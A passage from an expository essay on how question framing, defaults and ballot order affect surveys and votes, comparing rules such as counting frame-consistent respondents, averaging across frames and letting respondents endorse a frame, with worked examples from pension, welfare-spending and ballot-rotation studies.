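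The same 60 percent results could come from a public that unanimously supports the plan. Each question might distract a different group with a minor drawback, and these people would say yes if they considered the plan as a whole. Without monotonicity, the share who prefer an option can be anywhere from *Y*(0) + *Y*(1) − 1 to *Y*(0) + *Y*(1), limited to between zero and 100 percent. That gives 20 to 100 percent for the hospital and zero to 87 percent for "too little".

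Monotonicity is easiest to defend for defaults. If some people accept whatever the default is and others choose for themselves, changing the default can only move people towards the new one. Monotonicity is much harder to defend for emphasis frames, because the same consideration can attract one person and put off another. A city could check for this by comparing drivers with bus passengers, who would show large effects in opposite directions. A within-person design would show the switching directly, unless carry-over hid it. But if the opposing groups do not differ in any trait the survey records, a split ballot with two frames will not detect them.

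### What totals reveal about individuals

More frames make it possible to test some of these assumptions. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study products that a seller can highlight, for instance with a "best-seller" banner. They assume that highlighting a product can make it more attractive to a buyer but never less, which serves much the same purpose as monotonicity. They ask what an analyst who sees only total sales can learn about individual buyers.

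One of their examples has two products, *a* and *b*, and four frames. Buyers choose *a* 70 percent of the time when the seller highlights only *a*, 10 percent when the seller highlights only *b*, 40 percent when both are highlighted, and 60 percent when neither is. Anyone who buys *a* when only *b* is highlighted must always buy *a*, so 10 percent of buyers always do. By the same reasoning, 30 percent always buy *b*, which brings the share of consistent buyers to 40 percent. Goldin and Reck's formula, applied to the two extreme frames, gives the same share.

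The remaining 60 percent all buy the highlighted product when there is only one banner, but they differ in what they buy when there are two banners or none. The sales figures show only that those who pick *a* in both of these situations make up between 20 and 30 percent of all buyers. Even with four frames, totals can show how many people resist the frame without showing exactly how the others respond.

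The totals can also show that the model is wrong. Suppose 70 percent of buyers choose product *a* over *b* and *c* when nothing is highlighted. That share falls to 45 percent if either *b* or *c* has a banner and to 10 percent if both do. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that this pattern contradicts their assumptions. Under those assumptions, a buyer who abandons *a* for *b* when both rivals have banners would also do so when only *b* has one, and the same goes for *c*. Each banner alone lowers *a*'s share by 25 points, so both together can lower it by at most 50, leaving *a* with at least 20 percent.

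A survey could include a simpler check of the same kind by varying both the programme's name and the order of the answers. If "assistance to the poor" raised support for spending when "too little" came first but lowered it when "too little" came last, the name could not be shifting everyone's answers in the same direction.

### Whether frame-sensitive people should count

Even if all four assumptions hold, an organiser needs a reason to ignore 41 percent of the public. One possible reason, which Goldin and Reck attribute to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, is that people whose choices depend on the frame may have no preference that deserves weight. On this view, 39 percent is the final answer to the welfare question, because the other respondents had no settled opinion to report. Counting their answers would only give more influence to whoever chose the name.

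This is a reasonable view of someone who has never thought about a subject and answers to be polite. But a changeable answer is weak evidence that a person has no preference. An employee who stays in whichever pension scheme the company chose will still be richer or poorer in retirement depending on that choice. In the explanation of default effects that Goldin and Reck use most often, such people have a definite preference but have not considered both options. Similarly, the drivers and bus passengers in the hospital example know what they want, but each question makes some of them overlook a drawback.

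A more modest defence is that frame-sensitive people care less about the outcome. If following the default makes little difference to someone, it may not be worth their time to think about it, and leaving them out resembles ignoring people who do not bother to vote. But people also differ in how hard it is for them to stop and think. Someone with two jobs may have as much at stake as a colleague and less time to read the forms. *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* (Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef, 2020), a summary of Dutch research on pension choices, reports that people for whom a default may be unsuitable choose it just as often as others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow defaults only when little depends on the choice. Frame-sensitive respondents also differ from people who knowingly do not vote, because they answer the question and never learn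 that their answer did not count.

This method also excludes some groups more than others. At the American company, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, after Goldin and Reck adjusted for age, sex and race. Among consistent employees, the higher-paid group was also about 41 points more likely to want the pension than the lower-paid group. Counting only consistent employees therefore gives too much weight to the group that most wants the pension.

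The low-paid employees who declined to enrol were not obviously confused either. The employer's contributions became theirs only after two years, and Goldin and Reck found that groups whose members tended to leave sooner were less keen to enrol. Declining may be the better choice for someone who expects to leave within a year. Adjusting for pay gives such people more weight, but this assumes that the low-paid employees who switched want the same things as those who did not.

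Correcting for this is harder because different frames seem to affect different kinds of people. In a randomised survey experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (de Bresser and Knoef, 2025), respondents could keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them. One default was a three-year suspension and another was a three-year doubling. Each of these raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, but they affected different people. The suspension default had most effect on people with low incomes and large pension entitlements. The doubling default mainly affected people who were patient and did not procrastinate, and especially those who were impulsive, a combination that would have been hard to predict. An unpublished earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving*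 (2019), also found that the suspension default affected women more than men and university graduates less than others.

These results are about defaults and savings, and sensitivity to wording may follow a different pattern. Rasinski found that the names of spending programmes affected people with more education as well as those with less, which suggests that it does. Either way, who the count leaves out depends on the frames in the set. Using the suspension default would exclude more people on low incomes than using the doubling default, even though the two effects look equally large in the totals.

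This lets the organiser influence the result. Suppose someone adds a third, harsher name for "welfare" under which only 10 percent say "too little", and suppose that harsher names only move people away from that answer. Consistent supporters of higher spending fall from 23 to 10 percent of the public, while consistent opponents stay at 36 percent. Among consistent respondents, the share saying "too little" drops from 39 to 22 percent, although nobody changed their answer to either original question.

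## Averaging the answers across frames

Averaging includes the respondents whom a count of consistent people leaves out. In the welfare example, the equally weighted average for "too little" is (23 + 64)/2, or 43.5 percent, so "not too little" wins with 56.5 percent. If a split ballot gives each name to the same number of people, the organiser can get this result by pooling the answers and counting every answer equally, and each person answers only once.

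The rule picks an option unless there is a tie, so it needs no default. It is also neutral, since "too little" would win with 56.5 percent if everyone reversed their answers. With the same data, it identifies the better-supported option more often than a search for a frame-invariant majority does. In the earlier calculation, the option with 54 percent support had a majority in all five randomly drawn frames only 23 percent of the time, while averaging those frames would put it ahead about 93 percent of the time.

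Averaging also makes it harder to win a vote through wording. A phrase that would gain a measure 20 points in an ordinary referendum gains it only 4 when it is one of five equally weighted frames, unless its supporters can add more copies of it to the set.

Pushes in opposite directions at least partly cancel when the answers are averaged. Suppose support would be *a* percent without any framing effect, and that one frame raises it by *x* points while the other lowers it by *y*. The average is then *a* + (*x* − *y*)/2, which equals *a* if the two pushes are equal. In the welfare example, we know only that *x* and *y* add up to 41. If *a* can be anywhere from 23 to 64, the average, 43.5, is the safest guess because it can be off by at most 20.5 points, while any other guess could be off by more. Pushes in the same direction do not cancel. In the hospital example, both questions drew 60 percent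 support for a plan that 80 percent of voters opposed, so the average is also 60 percent.

This defence assumes that there is an underlying level of support, and that the frames push answers away from it. An influential theory of how people answer surveys casts doubt on that assumption.

### Considerations and the top of the head

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that on most issues most people hold a set of "considerations", each a reason for favouring one side, rather than a ready-made position. The theory has three axioms. First, most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. Second, people answer a question by averaging over the considerations that happen to be in mind. Third, which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently, including any that the question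 has just raised. A person who follows an issue closely may have many considerations in mind, while someone hurrying through a long interview may have only one.

The theory is meant to explain why people's answers change even when the question stays the same. Interviewers for the National Election Studies, an American survey programme, asked the same people the same questions in January and June 1980, including one about relations with Russia and one about the level of government services. Only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent could have done so by chance. Surveys with more rounds of interviews suggest that nearly all such changes are random rather than lasting changes of opinion.

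The political scientist Philip Converse had earlier concluded that many of these people have no real attitude and pick answers almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Others, such as Christopher Achen, blamed vague questions and held that the underlying attitudes are stable. Zaller and Feldman take a position between the two. They describe a teacher who in May 1987 strongly favoured higher government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education. The teacher had real reasons for both opinions, but different reasons came to mind each time.

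The teacher was part of a pilot study that Zaller and Feldman used to test the theory. Interviewers questioned 457 people about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans in May, and 360 of them again in June. A random half answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half had to talk about the ideas in the question before they answered. Between 36 and 48 percent of those who answered first showed some sign of conflict or ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75 percent of those who talked first.

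People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when the remarks came after the answer and about 0.4 when they came before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding errors, but people who have just given an answer may also look for reasons that support it, so the lower figure is probably the safer estimate.

A better test compares people whose reasons conflicted with people whose reasons did not. In the group that gave reasons afterwards, respondents whose remarks in both interviews all favoured one side repeated their answer 87 to 96 percent of the time. Those whose remarks were evenly divided repeated theirs 50 to 59 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, though there were only 7 to 11 of them per issue. The pattern was weaker in the other group. Conflict within a single interview barely predicted whether people repeated their answer.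 Like the teacher, people seem to see one side at a time and not notice that they are torn, so an organiser probably could not find the ambivalent respondents by asking them.

Respondents who had to stop and think gave answers no more stable than the other group's, and the less politically aware among them looked less stable. This contradicts the prediction that thinking for longer steadies an answer by drawing on a larger sample of a person's considerations. The comparison was flawed, though, because only the other group had an explicit option to say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many unsure people from that group. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes a poorer guide to their behaviour. Reasons that are easy to put into words may crowd out feelings, so extra thought may bring up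 a different sample of considerations and not just a bigger one.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged that the sampling model was still sound, but that his 1992 book, which built on it, had overstated how much of public opinion the model explained. For instance, hatred of taxes and fear of communism have shaped American politics without depending much on what leaders told people to think. Framing may have less effect on views this firm.

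### What an average estimates

In this model, a person has some chance of giving each answer under a frame, rather than one fixed answer. Suppose 60 percent of someone's considerations favour more spending on the poor, and she bases her answer on a single one. If nothing influenced which one she remembered, she would say "too little" 60 percent of the time. Suppose that calling the spending "welfare" reminds her of waste and lowers this to 30 percent, while calling it "assistance to the poor" raises it to 80 percent. The average over the two names is 55 percent. If the organiser replaces "welfare" with a phrase about hungry children that raises her chance of saying "too little" to 90 percent, the average becomes 85 percent, although her considerations haven't changed.

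The cross-frame average is therefore the mean of the considerations that the chosen frames bring to mind. It would match the 60 percent in her memory only if the frames happened to bring up favourable and unfavourable considerations in that proportion. A survey can't check this by asking her the question without a frame, because any wording frames the question.

The average also depends on how many considerations people sample. Suppose a respondent thinks of several and goes with the majority. If 60 percent of her considerations are favourable, the chance that she says yes is 60 percent with one consideration, about 68 percent with five, and close to 100 percent with very many.

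This can change the result for a whole public. Suppose that for 60 percent of people, 70 percent of considerations favour an option, and for everyone else only 10 percent do. The last column of the table shows the share of this public that would say yes.

| Considerations each person samples | Chance of "yes" for a person with 60% favourable | Share of the imagined public saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|
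| 1 | 60% | 46% |
| 3 | 65% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% |
| 11 | 75% | 55% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 60% |

The option loses when people answer in a hurry and wins when they take their time, even though the frame is the same. Hurried answers give more weight to the minority, whose considerations are more one-sided. It would be odd for the pace of an interview to determine whether strength of feeling counts, even if some people might welcome hurried answers as a rough way to register it. Asking the question under more frames does not remove the effect of pace.

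Zaller and Feldman think poll results are still meaningful if we read them as showing a "balance of considerations" rather than as counts of people with fixed attitudes. If 55 percent approve of a president, a different 55 percent may approve next month. On this reading, 43.5 percent for "too little" means that the considerations these two names bring to mind weigh somewhat against that answer, not that 43.5 percent of Americans hold that view.

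### How many frames an average needs

An organiser who wants the average to represent more than the frames actually used must treat them as a sample from some wider population of frames. The average then has two sources of error, one from the choice of frames and one from the choice of respondents. If the organiser draws *K* frames at random and divides *N* respondents equally among them, the variance of the average is

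*σ*²/*K* + *v*/*N*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of support between frames, and *v* is the average variance of individual answers within a frame. If we measure support as a proportion, *v* cannot exceed 0.25 for a yes-or-no question.

Only the second term shrinks as the organiser surveys more people. If the standard deviation between frames is 12 points and there are four frames, the first term alone produces a standard error of 12/√4, or 6 points. The next table gives the total standard error in percentage points when average support is about half.

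| Frames | 1,000 respondents | 100,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Sixteen frames and 1,000 people give a better estimate than four frames and 100,000 people. The usual margin of error covers the respondents but not the frames, so a pollster who reports only that margin can look far more certain than the evidence allows. In the welfare example, 1,000 respondents would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. But if the two names were random draws from a population of possible names, results of 23 and 64 percent would suggest a standard deviation between frames of about 29 points, and so a standard error of about 20. That figure is rough, because two frames are too few to estimate the spread well.

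The formula does not apply to hand-picked frames, because they may all bias the answers in the same direction. But the formula's first term disappears if the set already contains every frame that matters.

### Rotating names on the ballot

Elections come closest to this when the frame is a candidate's position in the list, because there are only as many positions as candidates. Until 1975, most statewide ballots in California listed incumbents first. The state's Supreme Court struck down that rule and rejected alphabetical order, and the legislature adopted a lottery followed by rotation. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) describes the procedure. Officials draw the 26 letters from a container to make a random alphabet, which sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district,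 the name at the top moves to the bottom. With five candidates, each comes first in 16 districts, and the statewide total is in effect an average over positions.

Ho and Imai used this system to measure how much ballot position matters, using results for 473 candidates from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference to Democrats and Republicans, but gave most minor parties an extra 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. In primaries, where party labels cannot guide voters, it gave Democrats and Republicans about 2 points. Candidates for the one nonpartisan office gained about 2 points in general elections and 3.4 in primaries. Ho and Imai estimate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primaries. Rotation therefore seems to matter most when voters have the least information about the candidates.

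Rotating the ballot order puts each candidate first in the same number of districts, but the voters in those districts may differ. Guidance from the Center for Civic Design (2025) cites a study in which George W. Bush gained 10 points in 2000 from being first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai reanalysed the California results of that election, where earlier researchers had reported a gain of more than 9 points. They found that the districts that listed Bush first happened to have more registered Republicans. When they compared first place with all the other positions, the gap fell to about one point, which chance could easily explain. An organiser who assigns frames to whole districts could likewise mistake a difference between districts for an effect of the frame, but can avoid this by assigning frames to individuals at random.

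The rotation also uses only five of the 120 possible orders for five candidates, and each candidate follows the same rival in every district except where they come first. If a name benefits from being listed next to a particular rival, rotation will not average out that benefit.

New Hampshire's primary ballots illustrate the difference between averaging over frames and drawing one by lot. According to *Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2010), the state used to randomise the order of candidates' names and then rotate them from precinct to precinct. For the 2008 primaries it dropped the rotation and drew a single letter to decide where the alphabetical list would begin. The letter was Z, which placed Hillary Clinton above Barack Obama on every Democratic ballot. Clinton won after polls had shown her as much as 13 points behind, and Miller suggests ballot order as one possible cause that commentators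 largely ignored. The draw was fair in the sense that any letter could have come up, but every voter saw the order it produced. Under rotation, each candidate would have been listed first for about the same number of voters.

In California's local elections, which also use one random order on every ballot, candidates do not all gain equally from coming first. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 of these elections and found that first place raised a white man's chance of winning a seat by just under 2.5 percentage points and a non-white woman's by almost 9. Giving each candidate first place equally often therefore cancels the effect of order only if they gain equally from it. Suppose that in a two-way race one candidate gains 4 points of the vote from being first and the other gains 1. If each comes first for half the voters, the candidate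 who gains 4 still ends up with 1.5 points more of the vote than if order had no effect.

### Positive and negative statements in Bangladesh

*What I say depends on how you ask* (Bloem and Rahman, 2024) tested another common way of balancing frames. Researchers who measure attitudes often present a series of statements and ask people how much they agree. Some people tend to agree with anything, so the usual advice is to mix positive statements with negative ones. Bloem and Rahman put six statements about mobile banking to 3,931 people in Bangladesh. One randomly chosen group saw three positive and three negative statements, and the other saw the opposite version of each. For example, one group read that mobile banking was easy to use and the other read that it was hard to use.

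The framing changed the share of favourable answers to every statement, by between 7 and 21 points. Because each group had a mixture of framings, the changes went in both directions. Their simple average across the six statements was about 2 points, but only because the increases and decreases happened to be nearly equal in size.

The cancelling worked less well when Bloem and Rahman examined who held which attitudes. They used two standard methods to combine each person's six answers into a single score. With one method, the average score for heads of households was clearly negative under one set of statements and slightly positive, but not distinguishable from zero, under the other. A researcher who used only one mixed questionnaire could not have noticed this difference, because everyone would have seen the same version of each statement.

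Bloem and Rahman propose randomising the framing across respondents and reporting each group's estimate separately, rather than pooling them into one average. They would treat the two estimates as bounds on the true value. For the welfare question, that again gives a range of 23 to 64 percent, which reflects the uncertainty better than 43.5 percent but is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to raise spending. This approach also assumes that the true value lies between the two estimates, which is false if both frames push support in the same direction, as in the hospital example.

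### Whether randomising hides the problem

Zaller and Feldman regard randomised question order as a "patch-up". They argue that researchers who use it still assume each respondent has a true attitude, and merely stop the evidence against that assumption "from becoming conspicuous". For instance, a reader who saw only a pooled figure from the reporters experiment would have no reason to suspect that the earlier question had affected the answers.

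That is a good objection to publishing only the average. It has less force against an organiser who also publishes the result under each frame, which the survey has already produced. Averaging does not require the idea of a true attitude either, since an organiser can also average a balance of considerations. But the objection does rule out treating the average as the opinion people would have had if nobody had framed the question.

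### The pull toward 50 percent

Goldin and Reck raise a more practical difficulty. They note that if a referendum assigns two wordings evenly at random, the result moves toward 50 percent. Someone who would vote yes under one wording and no under the other has an equal chance of receiving each, so such people split evenly on average, whatever they want. If *c* is the share of voters who are consistent and *s* is the share of those who vote yes, the expected result is

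*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × ½.

In the welfare example, if monotonicity holds, 23 percent of respondents answer "too little" under both frames and 41 percent switch. The average counts half of those who switch, or 20.5 points, as "too little", for a total of 43.5 percent.

The pull toward 50 percent never moves a result past that point, so it does not change the winner under simple majority rule. But it can change the outcome of a vote that needs a supermajority. Suppose a charter amendment needs two-thirds, 60 percent of voters are consistent, and 75 percent of those support it. If the other voters split evenly, the expected result is 65 percent, and the amendment fails. To pass, it would need support from about 78 percent of the consistent voters. If less than a third of voters were consistent, the amendment could not be expected to pass even if all of them supported it.

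Randomising the order of candidates has a similar effect on voters who pay no attention to the names. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) studies ballots on which voters rank candidates by filling in a grid. Some voters appear to fill in a shape, such as a diagonal line, regardless of who is listed. In a survey about two Alaskan elections, 31 and 37 percent of respondents filled in the same pattern on two ballots, though at most 3 percent had seen the candidates in the same order both times. If the order is random, a voter who always draws the diagonal is equally likely to put any candidate first, so these voters favour nobody on average. However, they narrow the leader's percentage lead, and Atsusaka warns that they may affect results even when the order is fully random.

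Whether the pull is a mistake depends on what the people who switch want. According to Zaller and Feldman, many of them are torn, and it is fair to count a torn person as half a vote for each side. This is inaccurate for people who know what they want but accept whatever the default is. In the pension data, averaging the two enrolment schemes gives 67.5 percent in favour of joining. Goldin and Reck's two estimates for the whole workforce were higher, at 69.2 and 75.0 percent, because under both estimates more than half of the employees who followed the default wanted to enrol. If the company had required 70 percent support before adopting a pension plan, the plan would have been rejected based on the average or the lower estimate and approved based on the higher one.

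## Letting people choose a frame after seeing them all

If a person's answer switches between two equally weighted frames, averaging counts them as half a vote for each side, regardless of what they would say if they learned of the switch. Frame endorsement instead shows each respondent all the frames, asks them to choose one, and counts their answer under that frame.

Respondents, rather than the designer, then decide which presentation captures what is at stake. In the 1950 experiment on Communist reporters, some respondents might welcome the reminder about reciprocity, while others might think Russia's treatment of reporters is irrelevant to what the United States should do. Averaging weights the two frames the same way for both groups, whereas frame endorsement lets each respondent decide whether reciprocity belongs in the question.

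Under frame endorsement, a frame that nobody finds reasonable also doesn't affect the result, because a frame counts only if someone chooses it. With an equally weighted average, adding the harsher name for "welfare" that skewed the count of consistent respondents would lower the result from 43.5 to about 32 percent.

Only people who switch can affect the result through their choice of frame. If the two original names move everyone in the same direction, 23 percent of the public say "too little" under both and 41 percent switch. Let *p* be the share of switchers who endorse "assistance to the poor". Support for "too little" is then

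23 + 41*p* percent,

which passes 50 percent when *p* is above 27/41, or about 66 percent. With *p* at zero or one, the formula gives Goldin and Reck's limits of 23 and 64 percent. They narrow that range with further assumptions about the people who switch, whereas frame endorsement asks those people, though they may also change their minds about which frame to endorse.

### Preferences about preferences

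A judgement about frames should override an answer only if it has some special authority. In the 1970s, three writers developed the idea of a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. They weren't writing about surveys, but each offers some support for giving such preferences that authority.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. He sides against the craving and can say that it is not really his own will. Similarly, someone who answers "not too little" under "welfare" and "too little" under "assistance to the poor" might disown the "welfare" answer as a reaction to a word. That is a good reason to treat the answer she endorses as more fully hers, but not to think it wiser, because Frankfurt accepts that people can form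 such commitments carelessly. They can also have conflicting wishes about which desire should win.

Richard Jeffrey put the idea into the notation of decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). Let *s* be smoking and *a* abstaining, and let ≻ mean "is preferred to". A smoker who wishes he preferred to abstain has

*s* ≻ *a* and (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*).

The two statements don't contradict each other, since one compares actions and the other compares preferences. So it makes sense to ask people which of their preferences they would rather have. But this smoker still prefers smoking, and an organiser who recorded him as preferring to abstain would be wrong. A respondent might likewise endorse "assistance to the poor" because she would like to be more generous than she is. There is a little more reason to record the generous answer as her preference, though, because she did give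 it under one of the frames.

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), objected to describing a person's interests, choices and moral views with a single ranking. He proposed a "meta-ranking", which ranks several possible rankings of the same outcomes, for instance from most to least moral. Meta-ranking is the closest fit to frame endorsement, if we treat the answers under the two names as coming from two rankings of the same spending levels. Sen also allows a meta-ranking to be incomplete, which supports letting respondents decline to choose. But a respondent might favour "assistance to the poor" on moral grounds and "welfare" because she thinks it describes the programmes more accurately, so an organiser who asks which frame "should" govern has to specify the grounds. A meta-ranking also describes only one person's judgement and does not show how to combine many people's judgements.

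### Values that people have yet to form

Unlike Frankfurt's addict, who knows what he wants at both levels, many survey respondents do not know what they want. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) argued in *Knowing What You Want* that questions can shape such people's answers. The questions can confuse them, imply that one response is "correct", or suggest that opinions ought to be clearer and more extreme than they are. By their account, researchers usually assume that people hold fairly definite values and that careful questions can bring these out without altering them.

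*Measuring labile values* ("labile" means easily changed) deals with the same problem and concludes that there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the questioner admits to helping create the values. The questioner might also give people analytical tools to broaden their view of the issue. Even great care may not remove a basic conflict in someone's values, and then we may have to admit that we do not know what we want and act accordingly. Goldin and Reck cite Fischhoff in giving a reason to exclude frame-sensitive people from the count, but *Measuring labile values* advises helping them first.

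Later work describes this help in more detail. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) say that people build specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. The better people understand what is influencing them, they argue, the better their chance of learning what they want. This is a direct argument for showing people all the frames, since someone who has seen only "welfare" cannot know how the word affects their answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) are more demanding. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, they argue that surveys asking what people would pay for an environmental good require too much of respondents, and they propose using decision analysis to break the problem into parts.

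Frame endorsement follows only some of this advice. It shows respondents how the questioner influences their answers, but it replaces a conversation with a fixed menu of frames. A menu is cheaper with thousands of respondents and leaves less room for an interviewer to steer them, but it doesn't help someone who needs a consideration that none of the frames mentions.

### Four protocols

An organiser can show people all the frames and then ask for quite different things.

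| Protocol | What the respondent does | What the organiser counts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a frame | Answers under every frame, then picks the one that should govern | The answer under that frame |
| Revise | Sees their own conflicting answers together and changes them until they agree | The shared answer |
| Answer once | Reads all the frames, then gives a single answer | That answer |
| Decline | Says that no frame should govern | Whatever a rule fixed in advance prescribes |

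When respondents choose a frame, the organiser should apply each choice only to the person who made it. Holding a vote and using the winning frame for everyone can reverse the result. Suppose 70 percent of consistent respondents endorse "welfare" and 70 percent of switchers endorse "assistance to the poor". "Welfare" wins the vote with about 54 percent, and under that name only 23 percent say "too little". If each person's choice governs only their own answer, about 52 percent say "too little". The results differ because the vote lets consistent respondents help choose the frame for switchers, even though their own answers don't depend on it.

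If everyone revises until they give the same answer under every frame, the overall result will also be the same under every frame. A search for a frame-invariant majority, a cross-frame average and a count of consistent respondents will then all give the same winner. But some people may refuse to revise, and the organiser must either press them or find another way to count them.

A single answer given after seeing all the frames is the easiest to collect and can be counted like any other vote. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes two earlier studies of this kind, by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and Druckman (2001). People chose between a risky and a safe option described in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. In both studies, the share choosing the risky option under the combined description fell between the shares under the separate ones.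 Druckman treated the combined result as a measure of preferences free of any particular frame. McNeil and colleagues said only that the combined description might be more helpful, because it drew attention to both good and bad outcomes. The intermediate result could come from better judgement, or from some people following one description and some the other. Neither study recorded how the same person answered under different frames, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

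Declining to choose is the honest response for someone who sees merit in both frames, but the organiser still has to decide how to count it. Suppose the 41 percent of respondents who switch consist of 25 percent who endorse "assistance to the poor" and 16 percent who decline. "Too little" then has 48 percent, "not too little" has 36 percent, and 16 percent have no answer. If the organiser leaves out those who declined, "too little" wins with 57 percent. Splitting them evenly gives it 56 percent. But if an increase in spending needs the support of more than half of all respondents, it fails with 48 percent, so a default can decide the result here too.

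### Students reconsider their retirement investments

The most detailed study of the revision protocol concerns choices between risky investments. Benjamin and colleagues recruited 596 Cornell students, about 90 percent of them between 18 and 22, and asked them to imagine investing for retirement. The payoffs were hypothetical yearly amounts to live on from age 65. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the procedure.

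All the choices came from one decision tree. At 35, the investor picks a safe portfolio or a risky one. The risky portfolio does well or badly with equal probability, and at 50 the investor again picks between a safe and a risky option. The students made 37 choices under seven frames. Some frames showed a single decision, some showed the whole tree, and others compared complete plans or the gambles those plans amounted to. The frame strongly affected some choices. For example, 25 percent of students chose one plan when the screen showed its two stages of chance separately, and 43 percent chose it when the screen showed only the overall odds.

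Benjamin and colleagues ordered the frames so that each neighbouring pair tested one axiom, or principle, of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. When a student's choices under two neighbouring frames conflicted, the student saw both on one screen and said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could pick either one. They could also change their minds and keep both choices or reverse both. Students whose choices were circular, such as preferring plan A to B, B to C and C to A, could rank the plans or refuse to. Each session included two rounds of both exercises.

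The next table shows how often the 237 returning students broke each principle, as a percentage of the opportunities to do so.

| Principle | First session, start | First session, end | Second session, start | Second session, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what else could have happened should not change a choice | 12.9 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Choosing before an event should match choosing after it | 12.3 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
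| A later choice should be the same alone as within a full plan | 13.9 | 17.2 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Building a plan step by step should match comparing whole plans | 24.1 | 14.5 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Comparing plans should match comparing the gambles they imply | 22.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| A two-stage gamble should equal a one-stage gamble with the same odds | 26.1 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 8.9 |
| All six | 22.4 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 8.4 |

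Circular choices fell further, from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of the possible cases. Only about a third of the students had no conflicts between frames at the end of the second session, up from 4 percent at the start of the first. Some of the improvement disappeared between sessions.

Students may have been trying to please the experimenters. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked them to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed those only 1.9 percent of the time, while they brought conflicting choices into line 46 percent of the time. So they weren't simply changing any answer they were asked to reconsider, but they may still have felt pressure to be consistent, because the screens differed. For conflicting choices, the screen said that the student had chosen one way in one question "but" the other way in another, and Benjamin and colleagues now think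 "and" would have been better. The options also had the same labels in both frames, which may have hinted that the choices should match.

The students' own explanations are harder to interpret. Among revisions with a stated reason, 46 percent corrected a mistake, but 38 percent were made because answering the questions had "made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that thinking helped students understand their preferences. It could also mean that the procedure gave them new ones. *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals' Health State Valuations?* describes the same ambiguity in health research. If people had preferences all along, a changed answer is a sign of unreliable measurement, but if they form preferences while thinking, the change is a result of that thinking.

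Some evidence suggests that the students were moving towards settled views. Their initial choices matched 68.1 percent of the time across the two sessions, which were a few weeks apart, and their final choices matched 72.2 percent of the time. This gain is statistically significant but small compared with the fall in conflicts within each session.

### Where reconsideration made no difference

The exception in the table concerns the decision at 50. Students made that decision in one frame without having faced the earlier one, and in the other as part of a full plan that began by turning down a safe portfolio at 35. The share of these pairs that conflicted was about 14 percent at both the start and the end. The paper's introduction links this exception to the principle about seeing what else could have happened, but violations of that principle fell from 12.9 to 3.8 percent in the results.

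Benjamin and colleagues suggest that students may judge later outcomes against the safe payoff they gave up, which would make that payoff a counterfactual reference point. Their earlier abstract linked the exception to regret. They also tested a model in which people who have turned down a sure payoff become more willing to take risks. The final choices did not fit this model, because roughly as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Careless answering could also produce this pattern, but carelessness should have declined here as it did elsewhere. The best explanation is probably that a minority of students thought the earlier decision mattered, for reasons the study did not identify.

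Many students also defended their conflicts under the other principles. When they left a conflict in place, 57 percent of the time they said the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and another 25 percent of the time they regarded some of the options as equally good.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a frame that people would choose on reflection, which an organiser could then use alone instead of showing people several, but they found none. To their surprise, students did not even tend to revise towards the choices they had made under simpler frames. This supports asking each person, because a designer who picked the simplest frame for everyone would often have guessed wrong.

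Asking people to endorse a principle directly does not settle every conflict either. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants select general rules to make choices for them. Participants selected the standard axioms about 85 percent of the time. Selecting a rule expressed a clear second-order preference, but when the rule clashed with a choice they had already made, participants changed the choice only 47 percent of the time. They dropped the rule 13 percent of the time and left the clash alone 37 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they both changed the choice and dropped the rule.

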